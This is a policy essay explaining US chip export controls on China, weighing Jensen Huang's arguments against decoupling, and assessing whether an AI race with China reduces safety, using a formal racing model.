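# Industry leaders' case against US-China decoupling in AI, and the case for chip export controls

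## What decoupling means and how US chip controls work

Decoupling is the deliberate separation, partial or complete, of the US and Chinese technology sectors. In artificial intelligence it has mostly taken the form of export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer an item abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time its stated policy has been to reject applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

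Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, is the best-known critic of this policy. He and some other industry leaders argue that cutting off the trade strengthens Chinese rivals and makes AI more dangerous. Supporters of the controls answer that advanced chips are the input China lacks most, and that selling them gives away military advantage and time needed for safety work. Much of the disagreement is about what these chips do and who else could supply them.

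### What an accelerator does

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Almost all of the calculation is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor does relatively few at once, while an AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Compute is the amount of this calculation that someone has available.

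Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds in text, measures how far the model's prediction of the next word is from the actual word, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one), two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. A hypothetical but realistic model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 trillion trillion operations. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but a training run gets maybe 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need about 475 years. Ten thousand chips would need two and a half weeks, provided the links between them are fast enough, since the chips have to exchange results constantly.

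A developer with a tenth of the chips can take ten times as long to train a model, train a smaller one, or look for a method that uses the chips more efficiently, but each option has a drawback.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. That is far less computation than training takes, but it is repeated for every question users ask, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer need far more of it. Inference also puts more strain on memory, because the chip has to fetch the parameters to produce each token. A chip with fast memory can therefore run a model well even if its arithmetic is mediocre. The first US controls covered chips for both training and inference, along with the machines that make them, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip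 Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Where the chips come from

The American company Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design accelerators but have other companies manufacture them. They depend on specialised design software from American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys. In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, two doctoral students at the University of Manchester say US restrictions first targeted bottlenecks including this software, Nvidia's processors and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, which makes the Ascend line of accelerators.

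The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's accelerators. The US can restrict TSMC's shipments to China through the foreign direct product rule, under which a product made abroad falls under US export law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS expanded this rule in 2020 to cover chips that any firm made for Huawei. The October 2022 controls added versions for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers. All advanced chip factories use some American equipment, so in principle the rule covers nearly every one of them.

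An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In 2024 BIS restricted HBM exports to China and used the foreign direct product rule to extend the controls to South Korean firms that operate there. Changxin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to make HBM. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2025 the company could still buy American equipment because BIS had not put it on its list of restricted companies.

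Packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, is also a specialised business. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, says in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that China's chances of closing the gap in computing power depend on memory, packaging and logic chips (the processors themselves). The group grants that Washington has limited direct leverage over memory and packaging, but thinks Congress can still act decisively on logic chip fabrication.

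Most of that leverage comes from the machines used to make chips. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. American and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for the steps before and after. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the United States has worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments since 2022 to keep the most important machines from China. McGuire (2025) testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that controls on this equipment are the most decisive lever the United States has in the technology competition, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied machines.

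The last link is the data centre, a building that houses thousands of connected accelerators and supplies them with power and cooling. American cloud companies own much of the world's capacity, but the US and its allies have less control over this link than over any other. Data centres can be built almost anywhere with enough electricity, and a Chinese company can rent chips in one abroad and use them over a network, without the hardware entering China. In this debate, this is called remote access.

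Outside chip design and design software, US policy depends heavily on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, and on their governments' willingness to cooperate.

### How far decoupling can go

At the mild end of decoupling, a government bans one class of chip and leaves the rest of the trade alone. At the far end, Chinese models run on Chinese chips, programmers in each country learn different software tools, and scientists from the two countries stop working together. The Manchester students divide the process into three parts. Collaboration declines as joint projects, conferences and patent-sharing dwindle. Dependence declines as Chinese firms find local suppliers and Chinese papers cite less American work. The two countries also diverge technically as each builds to its own standards.

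A government controls only part of decoupling. Washington can stop the sale of a chip, but Chinese developers, along with Beijing, then decide whether their software gets rewritten for Huawei's chips. Much of the dispute over export controls is about that second step.

Few participants defend either extreme. The closest proposal to full separation is probably S.321, the "Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act", which a US senator introduced in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. The Manchester students think a complete break is impractical, noting that Samsung assembles phones in Vietnam but still gets critical components such as capacitors from China. They also find that, in AI, China relies on American work in basic techniques and the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing in robotics.

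In the preamble to its second round of chip rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was targeting "key, cutting-edge technologies" and aiming to avoid undue interference with commercial trade. It did not claim to want a complete break. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service still listed older-generation chip technology, open-source technology, materials and the training of Chinese staff among the things open to China.

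Some stakeholders want the controls on advanced chips removed entirely, according to the same study. That would still leave in place the separate rules on military buyers and chipmaking machines. Most of the debate is about how powerful the exported chips can be, how many can be sold, and which customers can buy them.

### How the rules measure a chip

To draw such a line BIS needs a number. The number it uses is total processing performance, or TPP:

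TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it does about half as many operations a second, so its TPP is about the same. The formula multiplies by bit length because otherwise a chip would look twice as powerful merely for working with shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest one counts.

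A chip's advertised speed can be the wrong figure to use in this calculation. Manufacturers often advertise speed "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip over zeros in the data. For the H100, this doubles the advertised figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which contained the first version of the measure, already instructed exporters to use the speed without sparsity.

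A later rule offers a rough check on the H100 figure. In January 2025, BIS exempted small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP from licensing, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this limit at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, so officials evidently had something like an H100 in mind.

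TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It leaves out the speed of the chip's memory and of its links to other chips, and Nvidia has designed products around both omissions.

### The rules since 2022

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted Chinese technology companies by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and others on its Entity List, so anyone selling them American technology needed a licence. But companies can reorganise. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government and reportedly moved research teams with it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. BIS also explained in 2022 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs commercial and defence research, so an exporter often cannot tell what a buyer will do with an item.

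The controls of 7 October 2022 therefore depended on a chip's specifications. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later named TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and items for Chinese supercomputers. It gave mainly military reasons, including the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons and faster battlefield decisions, but also cited mass surveillance.

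The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the link between chips on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. These sales were legal, as was DeepSeek's use of the H800 for its language model.

BIS concluded that chips just outside the rule could train models nearly as well as those it covered. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on link speed, which Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes as a response to workarounds. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. A die of about 811 square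 millimetres, close to the size of an H100's, has that density at a TPP of 4,800, so the rule covers smaller chips with as much computing power per square millimetre as a large chip at the TPP limit. Exporters could ship weaker data-centre chips to China only after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for a possible objection.

The same revision extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to buyers elsewhere whose parent companies were headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

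Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory. Its computing performance stayed under the new limits, and it was well suited to running models. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, and by May 2025 it also required a licence for the H20.

Chips could still be resold in third countries or rented to Chinese customers there. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without limit, while exports to China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries could each import up to about 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Small orders did not count against these caps. A data-centre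 operator that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance, up to 320,000 chips over two years for a company from outside the allied group. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the paperwork would have stifled American innovation and that the rule would have insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in the second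 tier. The licence requirement for China stayed in place. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it eighteen months later, in November 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). In January 2026, it began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes this arrangement and its 25% tariff. Nvidia has since halted the sales. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues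 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

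## The industry case for continuing to sell to China

Huang put his case to Congress on 1 December 2026, twelve days after the remote-access rule took effect. The full text is in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He began by saying that the United States must win the global competition in AI, a goal that supporters of the controls share. He then offered three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology; Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country; and open models should stay available alongside closed ones.

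The remarks are short, but Huang had explained the reasoning at length in two interviews. The first, in May 2025, was with the analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). In the second, in April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued with him about China for more than half an hour. Huang makes several arguments in these interviews, some much better than others.

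### Keeping Chinese developers on American tools

Nvidia's accelerators come with CUDA, a collection of programming tools and libraries made for Nvidia chips. Huang told Thompson that a computing platform grows through a feedback loop: more machines in use attract more developers, their software makes the machines more useful, and the company sells more machines. His main argument for selling to China extends this loop across borders. It goes roughly like this:

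- About half of the world's AI developers are in China.
- A model runs best on the kind of hardware its developers used.
- Chinese companies publish many of their models openly, and people everywhere download them.
- So whichever chips Chinese developers use will have an advantage in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

If export controls push those developers onto Huawei's chips, customers in all these regions will have a reason to buy from Huawei too. This is why Huang says America needs to be in China "to win their developers", as TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* reports. He told Patel that DeepSeek releasing a model on Huawei's chips first would be a horrible outcome for the United States.

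The figure of one half is shaky because Huang used it for two different claims. He told Thompson that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and a few minutes later that half of the developers are in the Chinese market. As he pointed out himself, many researchers from China work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they will keep using American chips whatever happens to exports. Still, China has many developers whose models other people want, and that is enough for the argument even if the share isn't exactly half.

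Patel instead disputed the link between model and hardware, noting that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips. Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that a buyer in a poorer country wants one that runs well without modification. They are probably both right. Anthropic can afford engineers to adapt its software, while a phone company in a developing country often can't. But once someone has adapted a popular open model to a different chip, everyone can download that version, and Nvidia would have good reason to do the work itself. When Patel suggested this, Huang said only that Nvidia would do its best. Huawei would then have an advantage, but perhaps only a temporary one, unless Chinese developers started designing models around features that only Huawei's chips have.

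Huang also told Congress that if American technology sets the global standard, the US government may have more power to decide who gets the most advanced chips. High sales alone would not give it that power.

### Huawei's home market and the comparison with 5G

Huang's other strategic argument is that a ban on chip sales to China helps Huawei. Chipmaking rewards scale, because a company that sells more chips can spread its development costs further and learn more from its customers. A ban removes Nvidia, the strongest competitor, from the world's second-largest computing market, so Huawei can grow at home without having to beat it, and export from there. Huang told Congress that the United States must not repeat with AI infrastructure the mistake it made with 5G mobile networks, where it ceded leadership to China. He told Patel more bluntly that the kind of policy Patel was defending had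 driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world.

The history of 5G supports only part of this argument. America had lost its big makers of mobile network equipment well before 5G arrived. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. The US government didn't put Huawei on the Entity List until 2019, so export controls can't have caused the loss. Huawei could buy American chips freely during most of its rise, and it still became the world's largest supplier of network equipment. The comparison does support the point about scale, since Huawei's huge home market helped it offer low prices abroad.

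It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from Washington. *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Beijing has tried to bar large Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips to create demand for domestic ones. Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95% to zero, and TechRepublic attributes the fall to Chinese policy as well as American restrictions. Even if the United States dropped every control, Beijing could still reserve the market for Huawei. The argument for selling is therefore stronger against an American ban imposed before a Chinese one than against an American ban that duplicates a Chinese one.

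Patel also pointed out that Huawei's chips have to compete with Nvidia's to win customers abroad. Huawei depends on an older manufacturing process, known as 7 nanometre, because China can't buy ASML's best machines, while Nvidia is moving to processes several generations newer. Huang answered that manufacturing is only a small part of performance. He claimed that transistors improved by about 75% between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, while the chips became 50 times better. On the US government's TPP measure, a typical Blackwell chip is a little over twice as powerful as an H100, so most of any fifty-fold gain has to come from memory, networking, shorter number formats and software. If Huang is right, Huawei can partly close the gap through better design, but it would have to match Nvidia in the things Nvidia does best.

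### Revenue

Opponents of export controls often argue that sales to China pay for American research. A chip company spends roughly the same amount designing an accelerator however many it sells, so revenue from China is mostly extra money for the next design. Giving up that revenue, they argue, slows American progress and hands the same money to a competitor.

Huang has come close to making this argument. He told Thompson that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, and that leaving it meant losing the profits, the scale and the chance to build an ecosystem. He said the restriction on the H20 alone had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion of sales, on which the US government would have collected perhaps $3 billion in tax. He repeated the point about taxes and jobs a year later, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has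 ‘all the chips they need’*.

The tax argument is straightforward, but the research argument is weak, at least for Nvidia. Nusca notes that Nvidia has left China out of its revenue forecasts since August 2025. Huang told Patel that Nvidia invests in American AI labs when they can't afford its chips. When Patel asked why Nvidia, with its resources, didn't develop several completely different chip designs at once, Huang said it could, but it had no better ideas than its current one. He added that with more money he would put more into the existing design. Still, Nvidia doesn't sound short of research funds. The argument might work better for a smaller chip designer, or for an equipment maker that depends more on Chinese customers.

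### American buyers first

Huang answers the worry that chips sold to China erode the American lead with the principle that American buyers come first. In October 2026 he told Fortune, in the interview that Nusca summarises, that Nvidia provides "the best, the soonest and the most" to American companies. He told Patel that the latest generation, Rubin, was for the United States. If US labs get the newest chips first and in larger numbers, the argument goes, they stay ahead, and Nvidia can sell older chips to China at little risk.

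The weakness of Huang's principle is that "first" and "more" describe only a ranking, when the size of the gap also matters. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one. If China buys four more, the United States still has the most computing power and the newest chips, so both halves of the principle hold, but its advantage has fallen from tenfold to twofold. Patel similarly argued that no particular threshold matters, because any extra compute helps China train better models and run more copies of them. Huang replied that any extra sale also helps the American technology industry, which is true but doesn't establish which effect is bigger.

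Part of Huang's answer is that China already has enough computing power to develop dangerous capabilities. He said it has plentiful electricity, so it can link larger numbers of less efficient chips, and excellent researchers who can get more out of each one. When Patel brought up Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, Huang said that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a kind abundant in China. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025) reports that he also pointed to cheap energy, along with lighter regulation, when he predicted in November 2025 that China would win the AI race.

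### The limits Huang accepts

Huang agrees that sales should have limits, though some critics treat him as if he wanted to sell everything to everyone. He told Congress that access to advanced technology carries risks, that not every sale should go ahead, and that "national security must set the boundaries". He told Patel it was a mistake to argue as if the only options were shipping everything or nothing. He also accepts that the government makes the policy and that Nvidia has to comply with it.

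This is a more cautious position than he took in 2025. Rediff's *Jenson Huang Lobbied Trump To Lift Export Ban On Chips To China* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that year that competition with China was "not a zero-sum game" and that President Trump understood that this computing technology was not a national security concern. That autumn he also warned that policies that hurt China can hurt America as much or more (Fortune, 2025). *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, repeats his three principles but leaves out the passage on Huawei and 5G. He also said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

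He did not say in either statement where the boundary should lie. He proposed no TPP limit, no maximum number of chips and no list of acceptable customers. His position is hard to test because someone who wanted to allow only the H20 and someone who wanted to allow Blackwell could both agree with everything he said.

### Whether dependence gives leverage

Chinese dependence on Nvidia is good for Nvidia's sales, but it gives the US government influence over China only if Washington might cut off the supply. That possibility also gives Chinese buyers a reason to prepare an alternative, and the reason grows stronger as the threat becomes more credible.

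Washington restricted H20 sales to China in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again that summer. The H200 sales that followed ended within a year. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years would be reckless to count on American supply. Retaliation is another problem. Mukherjee points out in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own leverage* that China dominates the processing of critical minerals much as America dominates advanced chip design, and that either side would invite a devastating response if it used this power fully.

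Huang replied that people rarely leave a computing platform, even when they have reason to. He gave Patel the examples of x86 and Arm, two families of processor design that customers have stayed with for decades. Replacing such a system takes a lot of time and effort, which most people would rather avoid. When Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without preventing strong Chinese competitors from emerging, Huang answered that programmers can't change platforms as easily as drivers can change car brands.

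This argument has some merit. China as a whole might be safer if every company switched to domestic chips, but each company would rather let the others go first. An engineer with a model to finish this month will use Nvidia's tools if she can get them. That may be why Beijing has had to pressure companies to buy Chinese chips. Continued sales would then delay Huawei, because fewer people would use its software, report its faults and write libraries for it. But delaying Huawei is less useful than having leverage over China, and Beijing can shorten the delay by putting more pressure on companies.

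The argument seems stronger for third countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Huang announced large projects in May 2025, have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to protect, so American suppliers could have real influence there. But the United States can sell to these countries without selling to China. To use this argument for selling to China, Huang has to rely on his claim that Chinese open models will spread a preference for Chinese hardware around the world, which so far has the least evidence of any part of the case.

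Huang's arguments for selling to China are in tension with each other. In July 2025 he told Chinese state television that China's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia (Geopolitechs, 2025), and in 2026 he told Fox Business that China has all the chips it needs. Yet he also says that selling to China would make it dependent on American technology. Patel asked him how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's while making no difference to what China can do. Huang answered that people with no better choice take the only one they have, and that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because they are easier to program.

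That answer is consistent, but it means that threatening to withdraw Nvidia's chips is serious only if they are much better than the alternatives, not merely more convenient, and in that case selling them also helps China's military and its AI companies. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, Kantrowitz (2026) noted a commercial version of the same problem, because if Anthropic could build Mythos on mundane hardware, perhaps other labs don't need Nvidia either. He thought the strongest case against controls was one that Huang only hinted at, that spreading American technology makes future models more likely to reflect American values. However, DeepSeek trained on American chips, and it is hard to see how the chips affected its models' answers about Chinese politics.

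### Where other executives differ

Industry leaders disagree about export controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports them. Patel quoted him as comparing the case for chip sales to Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, and Huang complained that the policy sacrificed the chip industry for the benefit of one company.

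Executives who favor looser rules want different things, depending on what their companies make. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the United States had to balance security with wide adoption of its technology, and that other suppliers would fill any gap it left. AMD would also like to sell accelerators in China, but its chips don't run CUDA natively, so the part of Huang's case that depends on programmers' reliance on CUDA doesn't support selling AMD's chips there.

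At the same hearing Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the race with China would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Huang makes a similar argument, but Smith's main complaint was about the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on sales to friendly countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip trade body, also attacked that rule, warning in January 2025 that it could hand markets to foreign competitors. Microsoft and Nvidia disagreed about sales to China itself. In late 2025 Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a Senate proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Microsoft buys accelerators in enormous quantities, so it stood to benefit. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that it never left American customers short. Huang had endorsed the principle behind the bill, but evidently preferred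 that Nvidia apply it voluntarily.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has complained that the motives for the controls look increasingly economic. Yet in December 2024 he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the ban on its extreme ultraviolet machines would keep China 10 to 15 years behind. That estimate casts doubt on Huang's claim to Patel that China would move beyond 7 nanometres. Thompson agrees with Huang about chips, but thinks Washington should instead restrict the equipment for making them, because machines are easier to track. ASML, which sells such equipment, would be unlikely to welcome that.

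Chinese executives are divided too. Patel cited DeepSeek's founder and the people behind Alibaba's Qwen models as saying that a shortage of compute holds them back, which suggests that the controls have some effect. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, which gains from Nvidia's absence, took a view closer to Huang's. He told the People's Daily in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind but that linking many of them together could make up the difference.

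### Nvidia's interest and Huang's credibility

ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out that Nvidia would make a lot of money from an open Chinese market. Huang has also faced questions about his own conduct since November 2026. He resigned on 12 November, according to NDTV's *'Turning China Into Enemy Not The Best Answer'* (2026). Press reports had described a relationship between him and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under US scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China. US officials reportedly believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him at Trump's urging, eleven days after announcing his resignation. Trump said in an interview, published by ChinaTechNews as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), that an investigation had found bad judgement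 but no wrongdoing.

The claim about Chinese intelligence remains an allegation. Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and had never given her sensitive information. He also denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits AI chips were diverted to China* (Harper, 2026) reports that he conceded under oath that some had reached China. *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) calls his answers largely evasive.

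The Straits Times column *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) argues that the affair has undone his years of advocacy, whether or not he was right. That may prove right about his influence in Washington, though he still has the president's support. But the affair is no reason to think his argument is false. He told the Financial Times in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones, before the earliest known photographs of the two together, which Nusca dates to June 2024. Thompson, who publishes a newsletter and doesn't sell chips, reached much the same view. Huang's stake in the outcome is a better reason to check the claims for which he is the main source, such as his statement to Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a year, than to dismiss his argument.

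## The argument that separation makes AI more dangerous

Huang argues for selling to China partly on safety grounds. NDTV reports that when Patel asked him what would happen if China trained a model as good as Mythos on Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that making an enemy of China was probably a mistake and that research dialogue was "probably the safest thing to do". In October 2026 he told a London audience that the US and China "absolutely must" work together because AI would be powerful and potentially dangerous, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says US 'Absolutely Must' Work With China*.

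Huang is an odd person to make this argument. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he called predictions that AI will destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. He could consistently believe that AI will cause serious accidents but not extinction, though he would then have less at stake in safety talks than most people who want them. In his Senate statement in December, he talked about America winning and didn't mention dialogue with China.

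Other people, who have no chips to sell, have made the argument more carefully. They think separation could raise the risk in several ways:

- Each side cuts safety work to stay ahead of an enemy.
- Researchers in the two countries stop sharing warnings and methods.
- The two countries run AI on unrelated hardware, so neither can easily check whether the other is keeping an agreement.
- The two economies need each other less, so a war, above all over Taiwan, would cost each of them less.

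The hardware each country uses and the cost of a war between them depend directly on who buys whose chips. Caution in AI development and contact between researchers could continue under a chip ban, and most people who make this argument want them to.

### Hostility and cut corners

Testing a model properly takes time and staff that a developer could use to build the next one. A developer who expects a rival to skip the tests is tempted to skip them too. Many people therefore see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disagrees. It argues that racing isn't in either country's interest, because it is dangerous for the country that races and makes its opponent more likely to race.

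*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) applies a similar argument to Beijing. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety, whereas reassurance from Washington would give them more room for precautions. Brundage and Werner didn't think Beijing saw AI that way yet. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the export controls themselves look hostile. He supported them in January 2023, but in May 2026 he told The Wire China that they were an "act of aggression", because they cover chipmaking equipment and advice from Americans as well as chips.

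Fear of China can also weaken safety rules in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting the idea of a race with China. It quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Lawmakers who agree with him will see most safety rules as helping China. But executives could make this argument whether or not Nvidia sells chips in China.

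So it matters how much hostility the controls add. The two countries were already rivals before 2022, and American companies race each other too. Controls may also widen America's lead, which could give it more time for safety work. A simple model shows how these two effects compare.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that its AI works is equal to its safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

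A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so it has two options:

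- Stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- Overtake, with safety just below s − Δ. The follower's own AI then works with about that probability, so it can expect almost s − Δ.

It has no reason to overtake if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public capabilities, which allows any number of teams and uses Δ for the gap between the top two.

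For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it stays behind and at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the follower would have overtaken, because its expected payoff would have been almost 0.6 from overtaking and 0.48 from staying behind.

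Suppose export controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.7. Safety falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the chance of disaster rises to 57%. If enmity had risen only to 0.5, safety would have been 0.6 and the controls would have helped. The break-even enmity is 0.6, which is 50% higher than before, because the lead also grew by 50%. Unless the leader is already completely safe, controls reduce the danger in this model only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity.

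Supporters of controls can also draw on this model. If the lead is 1 or more, the follower can't catch up even by dropping every precaution, so the leader can be completely safe however much the follower minds losing. A policy could therefore cause a lot of resentment without making AI more dangerous if it produced an enormous lead, but not if it added only a little to a small one.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, e, but in the derivation e matters only through the follower's choice. So if the United States is ahead, what matters most is how much Chinese leaders would mind an American victory. American feelings about China matter only if they affect what Americans do, or what Beijing expects them to do. That supports Brundage and Werner's emphasis on reassurance.

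### Where the model stops

The model can't show whether the actual controls have made AI safer. Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead, or the anger caused by a chip ban, into the model's units. The model also leaves out several things that matter in this case.

A lab's lead is measured against its closest rival, which for a leading American lab is often another American lab. If two American companies are close together in first and second place, slowing down a Chinese company in third doesn't change the leader's safety. Controls would then help only if something else, such as American regulation, slowed the race between the American companies.

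The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Mallaby is more worried about a Chinese company releasing an open-weight equivalent of Mythos that criminals and terrorists could use, some months after the American original came out. An AI system doesn't have to be the best to do that kind of damage, and the leader's precautions would not prevent it.

In the model, a team that falls far enough behind stops taking risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. An experiment with an idealised race is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger gap will make the follower more careful.

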